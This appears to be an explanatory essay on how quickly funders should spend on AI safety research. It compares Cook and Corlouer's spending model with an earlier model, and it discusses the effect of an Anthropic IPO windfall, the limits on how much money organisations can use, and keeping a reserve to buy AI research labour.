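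Under Cook's assumed returns, a dollar saved in 2022 would grow to roughly $3 by 2030, $8 by 2040 and nearly $20 by 2050. A funder who has a hard problem and expects AI late can therefore let her money grow until she can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. A funder who expects AI by 2030 doesn't have time for this, so her only chance of getting close is to spend quickly, even though each extra dollar spent in a year buys less research than the one before.

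The funder's starting wealth matters for a similar reason. With ten times as much money, she should spend a much larger share each year, because she can reach the steep part of the curve sooner. With a tenth as much, she should save more. For a small donor, the relevant amount is the combined wealth of all funders, because her own savings won't move the world along the curve.

### What a warning is worth

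Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm", a moment when funders learn exactly how long remains before AGI arrives. If funders had six months left and could spend 10% of their money in that time, U rose by 36%. If they had a year and could spend 20%, it rose by 56%. These are relative increases, so a 30% chance of success would become about 41% in the first case and 47% in the second.

In the model, a funder who expects a warning before AI arrives should spend faster even before the warning comes. She should do so even though the warning makes savings more valuable, by letting her use some of them if AI arrives early. Cook and Corlouer hadn't expected this result and suggested that the warning works like extra starting money.

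These percentages are less reliable than the main results. The model raises money to the power of 0.3 before a warning but 0.05 after it, so the comparison between spending before and after a warning depends on the unit of money. If the funder spends at a rate of $800 million a year and counts in millions, spending after the warning produces about a fifth as much research as spending before it. If she counts in billions, it produces slightly more. When a reader pointed out this error, Cook replied that it didn't affect the main results because they didn't assume any spending after a warning.

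Real warnings are also harder to recognise. METR's October report on Anthropic is probably the closest thing to one so far, and people who read it carefully still disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive. Even a clear warning wouldn't help donors who can't sell their shares for six months.

### Why an earlier model never exceeds 5% a year

An earlier, simpler model of the same decision gives much lower spending rates. In it, a group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend on AI safety research and invests the rest. Nobody knows how much research is enough. Everyone dies if the donors haven't paid for enough by the time AGI arrives. Otherwise, humanity survives and the donors can spend whatever money is left on other good things.

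If AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2050, the best spending rate in this model peaks at 3% a year. If the median arrival date is a century away, the donors should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. Even if it is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% afterwards. Cook and Corlouer's rates for an eight-year median were five to seven times as high.

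Much of the gap comes from the value assigned to leftover money. In the earlier model, leftover money is a benefit if humanity survives, whereas Cook and Corlouer gave it no value. The best spending rates were much higher in a draft of the earlier model that also gave it no value, and under some conditions the best plan was for donors to spend everything at once.

The donors can also turn any amount of money into research instantly, so they lose nothing by delaying a large purchase. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a late rush is wasteful because returns diminish within each year, and influence becomes more expensive while the funder waits. Cook and Corlouer also assume that capital grows faster, partly through new donors. With 20% growth, a funder can spend 20% of her capital a year without becoming poorer. When they lowered the growth rate to 5%, the recommended spending fell.

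A funder choosing between 5% and 30% should therefore ask what she would do with money left over after AI arrives. If she has a good use for it, such as helping people the transition has made poor, saving is less wasteful than Cook and Corlouer assumed.

### Spending and wealth in 2026

Funders now spend far more than they did in 2022. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gave about $80 million to AI risk work in 2021. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. As recently as March, Coefficient Giving had warned in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

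The money that might be available has grown even faster. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Much of this will go to causes such as global health and animal welfare. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a 2026 post on funding for AI safety, estimates that philanthropists will give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits this year, and that more than $100 billion in today's money will eventually be available.

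Whether funders now spend fast enough depends on how much of that wealth one counts. If all $100 billion were available today, spending $1.6 billion would be a rate of 1.6%, lower than Cook and Corlouer's estimate for 2022. If only $32 billion is available, the rate is 5%. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and Canelakes (2026) emphasises in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw their pledge and that its value depends on the share price.

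If the money does arrive, it favours faster spending now, because richer funders should spend at a higher rate in Cook and Corlouer's model, and because a dollar is worth more before the new money arrives than after. jefftk (2025) made the second argument in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* to explain why he might draw on his savings to give more than his usual 50% of income. At the time, a prediction market's median date for the share sale was June 2027 and people were discussing a valuation of $300 billion, but the sale came sooner and at five times that valuation.

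Suppose total giving to a field rises from $1.6 billion to $16 billion a year and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total. A donor who waited would need her savings to grow tenfold to do as much good as she could have done before the rise. This case for giving early is weaker for work that the new donors won't support. The inspection field might attract plenty of Anthropic money, while a campaign to pause AI development might attract very little and could still need her savings later.

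Forecasts of earlier arrival have the same effect. Cook and Corlouer used three median arrival dates, which were 8, 18 and 28 years away when they wrote. Ord's median is now 12 years away, and interpolating between Cook and Corlouer's first two cases gives a spending rate of 22% to 24% at every level of difficulty. This is only a rough guide, because Ord's distribution is broader than theirs and the starting stocks have changed. The AI Futures Project expects AI sooner than in any of Cook and Corlouer's cases.

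### How fast organisations can use the money

Spending $100 billion at a rate of 23% a year would mean giving $23 billion in the first year, about fourteen times the current total. There aren't enough good projects for that. If giving keeps growing by 60% a year, as it has recently according to the funding post, it will total about $25 billion from 2026 to 2030. If advanced AI arrived at the end of 2030, three-quarters of the $100 billion would still be unspent.

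*Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* estimates that annual charitable spending across all causes will rise by about $50 billion and argues that nobody is ready for it. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* therefore advises charities to show donors a credible plan for growing. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. Its typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and it approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

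Limited capacity lowers the amount a funder can usefully spend this year, but raises the value of spending that creates capacity. Cook and Corlouer leave this out because they assume returns diminish in the same way every year. Suppose the organisations in a field can absorb 50% more money each year if funders keep supporting their growth. Starting from $1.6 billion a year, they could use about $12 billion after five years. If growth started two years late, they could use only $5.4 billion by then. Coefficient Giving reasons that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

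In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a small grant that worked out this way. It gave $250,000 to a student-run summer programme with five fellows, which became MATS. Coefficient Giving says MATS now trains several groups of around 100 people a year and reports that more than 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving chose this example because it succeeded, and other small grants from the same period may have failed.

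Funders can also spend too fast. A funder who lowers her standards to meet a spending target might pay for projects that embarrass the field or draw good researchers away from better work. Neither model captures this risk, because in both, extra money always helps at least a little. Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep rejecting many good proposals.

### Saving money to buy AI research

The strongest new reason to save is that money may soon buy research directly. Cook and Corlouer thought last-minute spending on research would achieve very little, because only a few people inside the leading company would have the necessary skills and access. If AI systems can do much of the research, a funder could have thousands of them working within a day, as long as someone will sell her the computing power.

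*Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* compares spending money now with investing it to spend later. Its author guesses that an extra $1 billion for AI safety nonprofits today would lower the chance of an AI takeover by about 0.15 percentage points. The same sum invested and later spent on computing power, mostly for AI labour, would lower it by about 0.04 points with ordinary returns, or perhaps 0.1 points with better ones. Money spent now does more good by these figures, but the author would still save most of the total because funding the nonprofits until superintelligence arrives would cost only about $7 billion in today's money.

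That $7 billion assumes that investments double every year. With a 10% return, paying for the same growth in spending until the end of 2030 would take about $19 billion today. The author also expects a very aggressive investor to increase her share of the world's wealth 400-fold, but calls this estimate unstable. Commenters replied that borrowing to invest could wipe her out if her forecast were even slightly wrong, and that the best funds can't take unlimited money.

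Even with ordinary returns, cheaper research could make saving worthwhile. Suppose a dollar will buy ten times as much research in three years, and savings grow by 10% a year. A dollar saved now will then buy about 13 times as much research as a dollar spent now, so a funder should save it if she has more than about an 8% chance of being able to use it in time.

Saving is less attractive if everyone else can buy the same AI labour. If the total amount of research also grows tenfold and the value of extra research is inversely proportional to the total, each unit is worth a tenth as much. That cancels the gain from cheaper labour and leaves only the 33% return on her savings, so waiting is better only if the chance of using the money in time exceeds 75%. Cheap AI labour is therefore a good reason to save for questions that companies and governments will neglect, but a poor one for questions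 they will pay AI systems to answer anyway. It also doesn't help with treaties, training officials or other work that has to start before AI arrives.

Someone also has to work out how to use the reserve. The funding post's author isn't certain that a philanthropist will be able to buy computing power or use it well, and says that few people have studied the problem. Coefficient Giving acknowledges a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety and a funding plan. Paying a few people to write that plan and negotiate access in advance would cost little compared with a reserve of billions that nobody could spend.

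### Dividing a budget between early spending and a reserve

The funder can choose the size of her reserve without settling on a single arrival date. Suppose she is the only funder of her field and AI will arrive either early, with probability p, or late. Money she spends before the early date helps in both cases. Money she saves is useful only if AI arrives late, but by then each dollar buys G times as much as it would today. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, then:

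Best share to spend before the early date = p × G / (G − 1)

If the formula gives more than 100%, she should spend everything.

| Chance of early arrival | Each saved dollar buys 1.5 times as much | 2 times as much | 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 56% |

The share of her budget that a funder should spend early is never less than the probability that AI arrives early, however much her savings grow. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will arrive within three years, she should spend at least 30% of her budget in that time, even if she expects AI labour to become extremely cheap.

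Suppose money saved until 2028 will buy twice as much as money spent earlier. A funder who accepts the AI Futures Project's estimate of at least a 35% chance that advanced AI arrives before 2028 should spend at least 70% of her budget by then, while one who accepts Ord's 6% should spend 12%.

A new field probably couldn't spend 70% of a ten-year budget well in just over a year. The funder could instead promise an organisation in the field several years of money at once, as Coefficient Giving did with a three-year grant to Epoch AI that will roughly triple Epoch's capacity. The organisation can then hire people on longer contracts immediately, and if advanced AI seems close, it can spend the remaining money faster without applying for a new grant. But the funder has less freedom to move the money elsewhere if the field turns out to be a mistake.
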